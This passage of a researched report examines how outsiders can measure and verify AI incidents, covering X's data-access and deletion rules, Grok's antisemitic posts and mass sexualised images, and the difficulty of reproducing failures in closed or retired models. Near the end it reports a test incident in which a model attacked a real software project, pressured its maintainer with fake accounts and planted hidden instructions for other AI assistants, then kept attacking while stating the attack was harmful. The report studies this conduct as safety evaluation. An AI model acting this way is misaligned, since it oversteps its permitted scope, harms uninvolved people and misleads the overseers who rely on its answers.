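Courts have been fairly favorable to scrapers of public pages. In May 2024 another California judge dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data, which sells scraped data. Silicon UK's *Judge Dismisses X Lawsuit Against Data-Scraping Firm* quotes the judge's objection that X would "hold for sale information open to all". Proskauer, which represented Bright Data in both cases, reports in *California Court Issues Another Noteworthy Decision Dismissing Breach of Contract* (2024) that the company had won a separate scraping case four months earlier. But these rulings came from trial courts in one state, and they do not oblige X to give a banned researcher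 an account.

Even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend. X has also sued Media Matters for America in several countries, after the watchdog reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts. A US court had blocked the foreign suits, but an appeal court lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to request it, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). The ruling did not decide the merits of the Irish and Singaporean suits. Media Matters said that it had already spent millions of dollars, an expense few incident trackers could survive.

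### How fast posts and pages disappear

For the Pew Research Center report *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) collected 3,000 new public tweets every half hour from 8 March to 27 April 2023, nearly 5 million in all, and checked them daily until 15 June. By then, 18% were no longer visible. In 60% of those cases, the account had gone private or disappeared, or Twitter had suspended it. In the rest, only the tweet was gone.

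| Time since posting | Share of tweets removed |
|---|---|
| One hour | 1% |
| One day | 3% |
| One week | 10% |
| One month | 15% |

Saving posts on the day they appear will therefore preserve most of those that get deleted, but a monthly collection will miss about one post in seven. The losses are uneven. Nearly half of the Turkish tweets and a slightly smaller share of the Arabic ones had disappeared by the end, and tweets from newer accounts with few followers disappeared more often than average. A person who joins a platform to complain about an AI system would have that kind of account, so the complaints that trackers are already likely to overlook may also disappear the soonest. About 6% of the tweets disappeared and then came back, for example because a suspended account returned, so it is worth checking again for a missing post.

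These rates give a rough idea of how much deletion could have added to the 4.9-fold rise in the think tank's study. If 18% of the first month's posts and none of the last month's had disappeared when the team collected its data, deletion would have inflated the ratio by a factor of about 1.2 (1 ÷ 0.82), and the true rise in posted incidents would still be about fourfold. Posts about AI incidents may disappear faster than tweets in general, but they would have to disappear much faster to explain the rise.

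On some forums, users' deletions might remove evidence of AI incidents. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) reports that on three large Reddit forums where people ask for personal advice, users had deleted roughly half of all submissions, most within the first day or week. Someone describing a relative's dependence on a chatbot might well post in a forum like these.

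Web pages last longer. Chapekis and colleagues also tested almost a million pages that Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, had collected between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 38% of the pages from 2013 and about one in five from 2021 were gone. These are low estimates of lost evidence, because the team counted a page as lost only if the server returned a definite error, so a page that was still online with different text counted as available.

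Pew's social media figures are more than three years old and predate most of the changes at X. Repeating the study would be hard because Pew's team looked up 4.8 million posts every day. At the July 2026 price, doing that once would cost up to $24,000 and exceed the monthly quota.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

Sometimes the company whose AI system failed also owns the platform. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, bought X in March 2025. On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X replied to users with antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI announced the same day that it was removing the posts. On 12 July it apologised and blamed a code update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok prone to echo extremist views in users' posts.

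Many copies survived because the posts were so shocking that users took screenshots and news organisations around the world reproduced them. Together with xAI's admission, these copies leave no real doubt that the event happened. There is also some evidence about the cause, because xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, which keeps every earlier version of a file. The history shows that xAI deleted an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

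The copies are much less useful for measuring the failure. xAI's explanation included neither the removed replies nor a count of them. The screenshots show what people found most outrageous in the languages that journalists read, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of Grok's replies during those 16 hours were antisemitic. Outsiders also can't properly test xAI's explanation, because they would need a large sample of replies, each paired with the post it answered, to see whether Grok was abusive mainly when users were.

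xAI was still right to remove the posts, since leaving them up would have prolonged the harm. But it could have hidden them from the public and given a full copy to independent researchers, and there is no sign that it did.

### Copies that researchers must delete

A researcher who had been collecting Grok's replies through the API would have had a better record than any screenshot, with an ID and exact time for every post, but the contract would have required the researcher to delete that record.

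X's *Developer Policy* requires anyone who stores posts to delete or modify their copies when the originals are deleted or modified on X. This includes posts that X removes and posts from accounts that are made private. The policy and the developer agreement (X, 2025) both require these changes as soon as reasonably possible, and within 24 hours of a request. X's summary for developers sets a stricter deadline of 24 hours after X removes a post. It also gives developers ten business days to delete everything they hold if X ends their access. The policy makes an exception where the law forbids deletion, but even then it requires X's written permission.

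The rules on sharing make the loss harder to repair. Researchers may normally share only post IDs. The recipient must then pay the usual price to look up each post through the API, and gets only those that are still public. X's pages are inconsistent about the exceptions. The policy allows a developer to give each user 500 full posts a day by hand, while the summary allows 50,000. X's *Restricted Use Cases* lets academics share unlimited IDs for non-commercial research, while the policy allows only as many as X has approved in writing.

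Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 of a chatbot's replies on X and finds 50 abusive ones, a rate of 5%. The company then removes the 50, and the researcher deletes the saved copies, as the contract requires. A colleague who looks up the 1,000 IDs receives 950 harmless replies and 50 error messages, so the rate in the surviving data is 0%. The error messages show that 50 replies are missing but not what they said, so the colleague can't confirm the published 5%.

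Ordinary deletions by users would also shrink the dataset, by about 18% in three months at Pew's rate, but this would mostly make the study's estimates less precise. Removals by the company are worse because they target the posts the study was about.

The policy also requires developers to get X's written permission before publishing findings that identify or measure content that breaks X's rules. A study of abusive replies by X's own chatbot would probably need that permission. People who take screenshots in a browser have not signed the developer agreement, so most of its restrictions fall on the data developers collect, which is better evidence than screenshots.

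### Moderation that removes evidence of crimes

Platforms also remove evidence without anyone intending to hide it. Ihor Zakharenko, a former travel journalist, filmed at least 17 bodies in a Kyiv suburb where Russian troops had shot civilians trying to flee. Facebook and Instagram quickly took the videos down. For the BBC's *AI* (2023), reporters uploaded four of them from dummy accounts. Instagram removed three within a minute. YouTube put age limits on the same three and removed them ten minutes later. When the reporters tried again, the uploads failed, as did an appeal that cited evidence of war crimes.

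Meta and YouTube said they make exceptions for graphic footage in the public interest. YouTube added that it is not an archive and that people who document abuses should secure their own copies. The BBC's test was small, and filters may be more likely to flag dummy accounts with no history, but the test shows that the exceptions did not work for an unknown person with important footage.

That advice helps only if the witness still has one. The BBC also interviewed Imad, whose pharmacy in Aleppo was near the site of a barrel bomb attack in 2013. Years later, he needed to prove for an asylum claim that he had been there, but the videos he remembered had gone from YouTube and Facebook. Syrian journalists said that bombing had destroyed their own recordings. Mnemonic, a Berlin organisation that automatically downloads such footage, had three videos of the attack among more than 700,000 images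 it had saved before platforms removed them.

The AI Incident Database lists platforms' removal of evidence as an AI incident in its own right (*Incident 268*), because automated tools do much of the removing. Its sources include two 2020 Human Rights Watch reports, which found that platforms were taking content down in a way that prevents investigators from using it. The database has kept the full text of a BBC article, but not the videos.

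Evidence of other AI incidents could easily trigger the same filters. Footage of a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian is graphic, and a transcript in which a chatbot encourages suicide contains text that filters are meant to catch. Even when a user posts either one to warn people, the platform may remove it sooner than it would remove a complaint about a deleted file.

### Privacy, cost and AI scraping

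Privacy is the best reason for these rules. X tells developers that they must honour the intentions of people who delete a post or close an account. Reddit cut off Pushshift, a large independent archive of its posts, and Reagle notes in *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* that one stated reason was Pushshift's slowness in handling deletion requests. Some people used Pushshift specifically to find messages that others had deleted.

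But the rules go much further than this reason justifies. X's policy treats a company that deletes its chatbot's output the same as a teenager who deletes a post about a conversation with a chatbot, although the teenager has a strong claim to be forgotten and the company has hardly any. Exempting accounts run by companies and their bots from the deletion duty would have preserved Grok's replies with almost no harm to anyone's privacy, provided that researchers removed the names of the users Grok was answering.

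Posts by private individuals need a more cautious exemption. Researchers could keep a deleted post sealed and release it only to a court, a regulator or an approved reviewer. NetLab UFRJ's index similarly recommends that platforms keep removed content in auditable databases. An archive of posts people wanted deleted can leak, so it should hold only those that document a specific incident, and only for a limited time.

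Cost is a weaker argument. When Reddit announced its charges in 2023, the developer of an independent Reddit app said the company's staff had cited, in calls with him or her, the expense of servers and the "opportunity costs" of people not using the official app (Fortune, 2023). Running an API does cost money, but X charges developers $0.001 to read one of their own posts and $0.005 to read someone else's. Unless X loses money on the cheaper reads, most of the higher price covers something other than delivering the post.

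The third reason is that AI companies use the same interfaces to gather training data without paying. NetLab UFRJ's *The Data Transparency Crisis* identifies this as a cause of the growing resistance to outside access. Platforms can charge those companies without charging researchers. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told Axios (*Reddit CEO*, 2024) that commercial users should pay while access for researchers and the Internet Archive might be free, and Reddit's research access has stayed free. X's developer terms forbid AI training, whatever the user pays. X could offer non-commercial researchers the same posts for free under that ban, but it has mostly refused, even where EU law gives researchers a right to request access. It rejected NetLab UFRJ's application without giving a reason in December 2025, the same month that the European Commission fined it partly over researchers' access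 to data.

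## What could outsiders prove about Grok's sexualised images in January 2026?

In the month X turned down NetLab UFRJ's researchers, more and more of its users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. A user would reply to somebody else's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the edited picture in the same public thread. Several outside teams measured these images, each using a different part of the data. Together, their findings left no serious doubt that Grok was posting sexualised images on a huge scale, including some of children. But their totals depend on figures that only X could confirm, and none of the teams established how many of the people pictured had consented.

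### The surge and the two limits

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that requests of this kind grew throughout December. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who owns xAI and X, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, counted Grok's images using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. It found 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many.

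X introduced its first limit on 9 January, restricting image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. (The New York Times gives 8 January, possibly because it was still that evening in California.) Grok itself posted the announcement that Nolan (2026) quoted in Fortune. On 14 January X said it would no longer let anyone prompt the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Neither limit covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual images in private.

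In AI Forensics' samples, about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire before the limits, and fewer than 10% did by 13–14 January. Much of the fall had therefore happened by the time X announced its second limit. X may have tightened Grok's filters before saying so, or paying users may have asked for different pictures, since verified accounts requested 22% of the images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. A dated log of filter changes would settle the question, but only the company has one.

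### Six measurements

The simplest method was to collect the URLs of Grok's images. One analyst gathered more than 15,000 in two hours. When WIRED checked some of them, over 2,500 of the images were already gone, which is at least about a sixth of those it checked.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' first report on the affair, covers 20,000 images that Grok generated for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, using data that was public on 2 January. A small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, classified each image by whether it contained a person, how old the person looked and what they were wearing. It detected people in minimal attire in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed these proportions, though a sample that small can only do so to within about ten percentage points. Bouchaud applied no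 content filter but did not claim that the collection was complete, and it could not include anything X had removed by 2 January.

Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, analysed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5–6 January. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. According to TechSpot, Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised.

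Nana Nwachukwu collected some 500 posts through X's API. If they were a random sample, they would be enough to estimate a share to within about four percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a practice is common, but far too imprecise to measure something rare. If one image in 200 showed a child, a sample of 500 would contain only two or three such images.

Conger and colleagues at The New York Times had by far the largest collection, 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out the images containing women, a second judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They "conservatively" estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised pictures of women, which comes to 1.8 million of the 4.4 million.

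The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that X had sued over its earlier research, randomly sampled 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It used an AI tool to classify them and counted 65% as sexualised. Its definition, quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, covers photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, angles or situations, pictures of sexual fluids, and pictures of anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing".

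Four of the six produced a share that can be compared:

| Team | Images from | What it counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexualised images | 85% |
| New York Times | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

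Some of the estimates differ because they use different definitions. If 53% of AI Forensics' images showed people in minimal attire and 81% of those people were women, then about 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the New York Times' 41%. The periods differ, so the match could be partly coincidence. The Center's figure should be higher because it also counted men. Oh's 85% is harder to explain, and a busier or more extreme day is only one possible explanation.

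### How 12,995 images became three million

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's counts. Of the 20,000 sampled images, 12,995 were sexualised and 101 of those appeared to show children. The Center scaled both counts up to a total of about 4.62 million images:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 64.98%

64.98% × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

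A different random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The 95% margin of error for a share is 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ sample size). Here that is 0.66 percentage points, or about 30,000 images, which is 1% of the estimated three million.

The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 images. Each sampled image represents 231 on X, so 101 images become about 23,300. Chance could easily produce a count of 101 if the expected number were as low as 82 or as high as 123, so the 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

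These ranges cover only random sampling error. They assume that the classifier made no mistakes and that the 4.62 million figure is correct, and errors in either could be much larger.

**Classification.** *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on an AI news site, reports an F1 score of 95% for the classifier. The score combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that were flagged, so it doesn't show which kind of error was more common. If every mistake was a false alarm, the true number of sexualised images would be about 2.7 million, and if every mistake was a miss, it would be about 3.3 million. Either figure differs from the estimate by about 300,000 images, ten times the sampling error.

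A tool's good score on sexualised images is weak evidence that it recognises children well. False alarms in one of every thousand sampled images would account for 20 of the 101. Checking by hand helps, but nobody can be sure whether a synthetic figure is meant to be 17 or 19. The count also depends heavily on the criteria. AI Forensics' model classified 2% of the images as showing people aged 18 or younger, a group that includes adults of 18 and people who were fully dressed. Bouchaud examined that subset and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. If that rate had held throughout the Center's period, the total would be about 7,000 rather than 23,300.

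A later study shows how much an unchecked classifier can overcount. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined 50,041 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had generated an image. A model flagged 2,643 of them as cases where a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied, but a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526. Without that review, the measured rate would have been 5.3% instead of 3.05%.

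Engadget gives no source for the Center's total of 4.6 million, noting only that many analytics companies get reliable data through X's API. The New York Times' total of 4.4 million, for a period two days shorter, fits it well. But the Times' total comes from Tweet Binder, and if the Center's came from the same company or a similar one, the agreement shows little more than that both teams used the same underlying data.

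Oh's results suggest a much smaller total. If 6,700 images an hour were 85% of Grok's output, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour. Tweet Binder's count averages more than 20,000 an hour. Perhaps 5–6 January was a slow day, Oh's method missed images, or the two counts treated posts with several images differently. At Oh's rate, Grok would have posted about 2.1 million images over the Center's whole period, and about 1.4 million of them would have been sexualised if the share was 65%. Tweet Binder's count is probably the better guide because it covers more days, but X could have resolved the difference quickly. Neither X nor xAI responded to the New York Times' request for comment.

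### Consent

The Center didn't look at the prompts, so its figure of three million includes pictures of people who never existed and pictures that users made of themselves. Musk's bikini picture also meets the definition, although he shared it himself. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incidents monitor, nevertheless describes all three million as "non-consensual".

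There is strong indirect evidence that many of the people pictured had not consented. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts were requests for images, and the most common words in those requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini". Some women publicly objected to Grok's edits of their photos. But the 97.5% covers every kind of request to Grok, including fact-checks, so multiplying it by three million would not give the number of victims.

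Fontana and colleagues got closer to establishing consent because they read the requests. Of their 1,526 confirmed cases, 57 came from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture, and 1,469 referred to somebody else. Leaving out the 57 lowers the rate only from 3.05% to 2.94%. They acknowledge that wording is a proxy, because a user may have a friend's permission or may pretend to be the person in the photo.

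Fontana and colleagues' 3% and the Center's 65% measure different things, so the difference between them is not evidence that X's limits reduced the abuse. Fontana and colleagues began collecting data more than a month after the first limit, and they counted only explicit requests about real people, not every picture of someone in swimwear. They have no comparable data from before the limits and say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell.

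X refused the study team's request for data under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, so the researchers created ten accounts and used the same interface that a browser uses to load Grok's replies. They concede that this probably broke X's rules. X had also refused a request from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in June 2025, months before the surge, for data to help detect "nudify" services advertised on the platform. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the group complained and got no answer.

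### Images that had already gone

X had removed many of the images by the time anyone could study them. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children that the Center identified were still public. X was right to remove the other 72, and should have removed them all, but the removals made estimates depend on when the images were collected. A team that started on 15 January and could see only public posts might have found 29 such images instead of 101, and would then have estimated a total near 6,700 rather than 23,300.

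According to Engadget, the Center found that anyone with the direct web address could still open some images from removed posts. Investigators who had saved these addresses could therefore recheck some of their findings, but thousands of the images on WIRED's list were missing. Saving the images themselves would be more dependable, but the law generally bans keeping sexualised images of children, even as evidence. AI Forensics documented what it had found but did not publish it, and passed suspected cases from a later collection to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organisation that handles reports of child abuse material.

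Missing images can also distort a careful study. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the pictures from 1,436 of their 51,477 image conversations because users or X had removed them. The true share of abusive conversations was just under 3.0% if none of those 1,436 was abusive, and nearly 5.8% if all of them were. It is probably much closer to the lower figure.

### Figures that changed in the retelling

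Several of the estimates became less accurate as people repeated them. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported Oh's 6,700 images an hour as a daily figure, which is 24 times too small. AI Forensics' own policy brief describes Bouchaud's 50,000 posts as requests for images, although Bouchaud had found only that at least a quarter of them were.

The figure for children changed in the other direction. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center's figure was a central estimate, and sampling error alone could put the real number below 20,000. It also counted images of children in swimwear, some of which may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. The incident is still serious. Thirty images that a person has looked at are enough to prove that Grok produced sexualised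 pictures of children, and a company disputing the larger number would still have to answer for those.

### What only the company could show

A complete set of prompts, each with the photo the user supplied and Grok's response, would have answered the most important open question, because it would have separated edited photos of real people from images of invented people and shown how often Grok refused. Image collections can't measure refusals because a refused request leaves no image. The prompts would not always have proved whether the people in the photos consented, but investigators could at least have contacted a sample of them.

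Private use is even harder to study. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. This is good evidence of what Grok would produce, but not of how often people asked for it, because nobody outside xAI could draw a random sample from the app and website. None of the estimates of Grok's total output includes images that users generated on the app or website and never posted.

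The third gap is what the company knew beforehand. According to AI Forensics, X named generative AI as a significant source of risk in its DSA risk reports but did not mention Grok explicitly. AI Forensics' timeline also includes an "apology" from Grok on 28 December for sexualised images of two girls. A chatbot generated that text, so it is not an admission by xAI, just as the Replit agent's confession was not an admission by Replit. But the apology was public, so the company could have known about the problem before the surge began. Only internal test results, complaints and messages would show whether anyone at the company had warned about the editing feature, and what was done about it. The European Commission has ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026.

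Regulators could act without an exact count of the images. Canada's privacy commissioner investigated whether X and xAI had obtained valid consent to use people's personal information for deepfakes, and found in June 2026 that both had broken privacy law. The commissioner still relied on outsiders for the scale of the abuse. The statement quoted in Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* attributes the figure of "well over 6,000 sexualized images per hour" to researchers.

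## Can outsiders check a failure of a closed AI model after the fact?

Researchers could measure Grok's images because Grok posted them in public. Most AI failures happen in private sessions and leave at most one transcript. An investigator can give the same system the same prompt and see whether it fails again. With a closed model, which outsiders can use only through its owner's service, a repeated failure is good evidence that the system can fail in this way, but the investigator learns very little if the failure doesn't recur. The model may also be gone within a year or so.

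### Repeating the prompt

A language model chooses each successive word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on Monday and a harmful one on Tuesday with no change to the model. Suppose a failure occurs once in 200 runs. The chance that 100 repeats include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/200)^100 = 1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

An honest complainant would therefore have a 61% chance of looking mistaken. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, they would need about 600 repeats, because 0.995^598 is roughly 0.05.

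| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 100 repeats show it | Repeats needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 20 | 99% | 59 |
| 1 run in 200 | 39% | 598 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 1% | about 30,000 |

Conversely, 100 repeats without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. A chatbot with a million sessions a day and a failure rate of one in 200 would fail 5,000 times a day, yet about three in five investigators who ran 100 tests would see nothing wrong. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would take about 600 tests, which is practical for a one-line question but not for something like Lemkin's 100 hours with Replit's agent.

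Testers could previously make a model's output less random by lowering a setting called temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it among three sampling settings that the company removed from the October 2026 version of its API, which now returns an error if a request includes them. Google deprecated the same three in July 2026, and according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, two Gemini models ignore custom values. The loss matters less for rare failures, because at the lowest temperature a model gives more or less its most likely answer every time, and a failure that happens once in 200 runs is unlikely to be that answer. But steady output made it easier to see how changing one sentence in a prompt affected the answer, and testers now need many runs of each wording.

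The arithmetic also holds only if each repeat has the same chance of failing as the original session, which requires the same input. Besides the user's words, the input includes the system prompt, any files or web pages in the session and, in many products, a memory of the user's earlier conversations. Ezell and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, a changed system prompt led Grok to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Sending the same questions to the model without that system prompt would probably have produced ordinary answers. Products built on an API often add their own instructions, so a tester who uses the API directly can easily be testing a different setup from the one that failed.

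A model can also change while its name stays the same. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. Anyone who tried to reproduce a flattering reply in May was testing a different version of the model. Ezell and colleagues recount that even OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Outsiders who could only send prompts to the model had no way to determine the cause.

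A model's reasoning is even harder to check. Ordinary users usually see only a summary of the reasoning trace, or nothing at all. A summary may well leave out the sentence that would show whether the model misread an instruction or understood it and carried on anyway.

### When the version is gone

Outsiders can no longer rerun the Replit incident through Anthropic's API. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models behind the agent, on 15 June 2026, eleven months after Lemkin lost his database. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so an old version may remain available there a little longer. Once every service has retired a version, outsiders can't check its failures by rerunning it.

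The three largest American developers handle retirement differently. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Company | Notice before retirement | What a request for the old model returns | Commitment to keep the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for most models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | Nothing, unless the customer has bought dedicated capacity | None in its deprecation policy |
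| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | An error | Yes, for at least the company's lifetime |
| Google | Varies; 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro | An answer from a newer model, in several recent cases | None in its release notes |

Google sometimes redirects requests for one Gemini model to another, which is convenient for customers but can mislead investigators. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts Google's announcements, Gemini 3.8 Flash has answered all requests addressed to Gemini 2.5 Pro since 1 December. Anyone who tests "Gemini 2.5 Pro" this week is therefore testing a different model, and a test that finds no fault isn't evidence about the original. Google announces these switches, but a tester who records only the requested model name will have a false record of which model answered.

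Providers can also switch models quickly. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October 2026 and will redirect its traffic to a successor on 15 December, nine weeks later. On 18 September, Google closed its 2.5 models to new users but described them as "not deprecated". Six weeks later, it announced the end of 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI's notice periods are longer, but it can remove a model from ChatGPT well before removing it from the API. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but will offer it through the API until 1 April 2027. Between those dates, an investigator can access the model but not the combination of model, system prompt and memory that a ChatGPT user had. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 in the API on 11 December 2026.

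Retirement need not be permanent if the company keeps the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic says it cannot keep them all in service because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, in January 2026. Paying users can still use Opus 3, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that this is an exception.

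A company's promise to preserve a model's weights is useful because a court or regulator could later ask for a test that would be impossible without them. But the promise is voluntary, so the company could change its mind, and it gives outsiders no right to request a test. To reproduce an incident, an investigator would also need the rest of the system as it was at the time.

Logs usually expire before the model is retired. In 2025, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, Anthropic's default retention period was also 30 days, and Google's policy for the Gemini API was 55 days. If someone complains two months after a session, the model may still be available but the record of the session may be gone.

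### What a share link proves

A share link avoids some of these problems because it preserves the original output. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who relied partly on share links in their search of X, write that the links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is roughly true of the text, but a genuine transcript can still mislead readers.

The shared page of a chatbot conversation may omit what led to a harmful reply. The user may have told the chatbot to answer every question as a villain in a novel, in account settings that the page doesn't display. The instruction that produced the reply may have been in an attached file that the page leaves out. Many chatbots also let users request a new answer to the same message. If one answer in 200 is a failure, a user who keeps requesting new answers has a 95% chance of getting a failure within about 600 attempts, and the shared page may not show the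 harmless answers.

A share link is good evidence that the company's system produced a particular text after the messages shown, but poor evidence of how often that happens or what else the model had been given. An investigator should ask the user for the account's custom instructions, saved memories and any attached files, and should save the page the same day in case the link disappears. Share links are also of limited use for investigating agents, whose most important actions may have happened in a terminal or browser outside the chat.

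### A replay with full access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had nearly everything an ordinary investigator lacks when it examined an accident in its own testing. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which the model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs in ways that affected real people and organisations.

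In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, the model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. That suggests a fairly innocent explanation, in which the model attacked because it took everyone involved to be fictional. A transcript can't test this, because it contains what the model wrote but not what it would have done with better information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested it by replaying the incident:

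1. They stopped the original transcript just before the model submitted the malicious code and condensed it into a summary. Agent software does this routinely in long tasks, when the record outgrows what the model can read at once.
2. They edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real.
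3. They let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access invented the results of its actions, so nothing reached the outside world.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four edits, the model began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and harmful, but it attacked anyway. Even with all 16 edits, it continued to attack in every run the team observed. When the team added a section to the summary with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

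Twenty-five runs give only a rough estimate of the rate (the 95% range is about 3% to 31%), and the edited summary contradicted itself in places because it still contained the model's earlier plan. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that an instruction about scope would normally come from the system prompt or the user. Still, the results fit poorly with the innocent explanation that the model attacked only because it lacked information, since such a model should have stopped at some point as the information accumulated.

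People without this kind of access can often test a chatbot only by asking whether it would do something harmful. Here, that test would have produced reassuring answers from a model that then went ahead with the attack. Six of the seven models in the replay showed this kind of gap between answers and actions, although for some of them it depended on how the team worded the question.

Järviniemi and colleagues could also read the models' full reasoning. Of the runs where a model attacked, between 11% and 57% contained any explicit thought about real-world harm, depending on the model. They also listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that appeared when they asked models whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human who uses such an assistant would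 have the same file. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training rewarded the model for finishing tasks. They concede that their evidence for this is indirect, because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model. Even AISI had less access than Ezell and colleagues propose in their framework.

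To test whether the incident was a fluke, the team also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in at most 1%. This is strong evidence that the incident was not a fluke, but weaker evidence that Anthropic fixed the problem in its later models. Mythos 5 mentioned suspecting a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs. The later models suspected one far more often, and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

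AISI could do this because it had run the original test and held the complete transcript, because Anthropic still served the model, and because both organisations had agreed who could read what. A journalist who tried the same prompts on a publicly available Claude model would have faced safeguards that were turned off in AISI's test, and would have learned nothing about the incident from a refusal.

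### Waiting for the company to disclose

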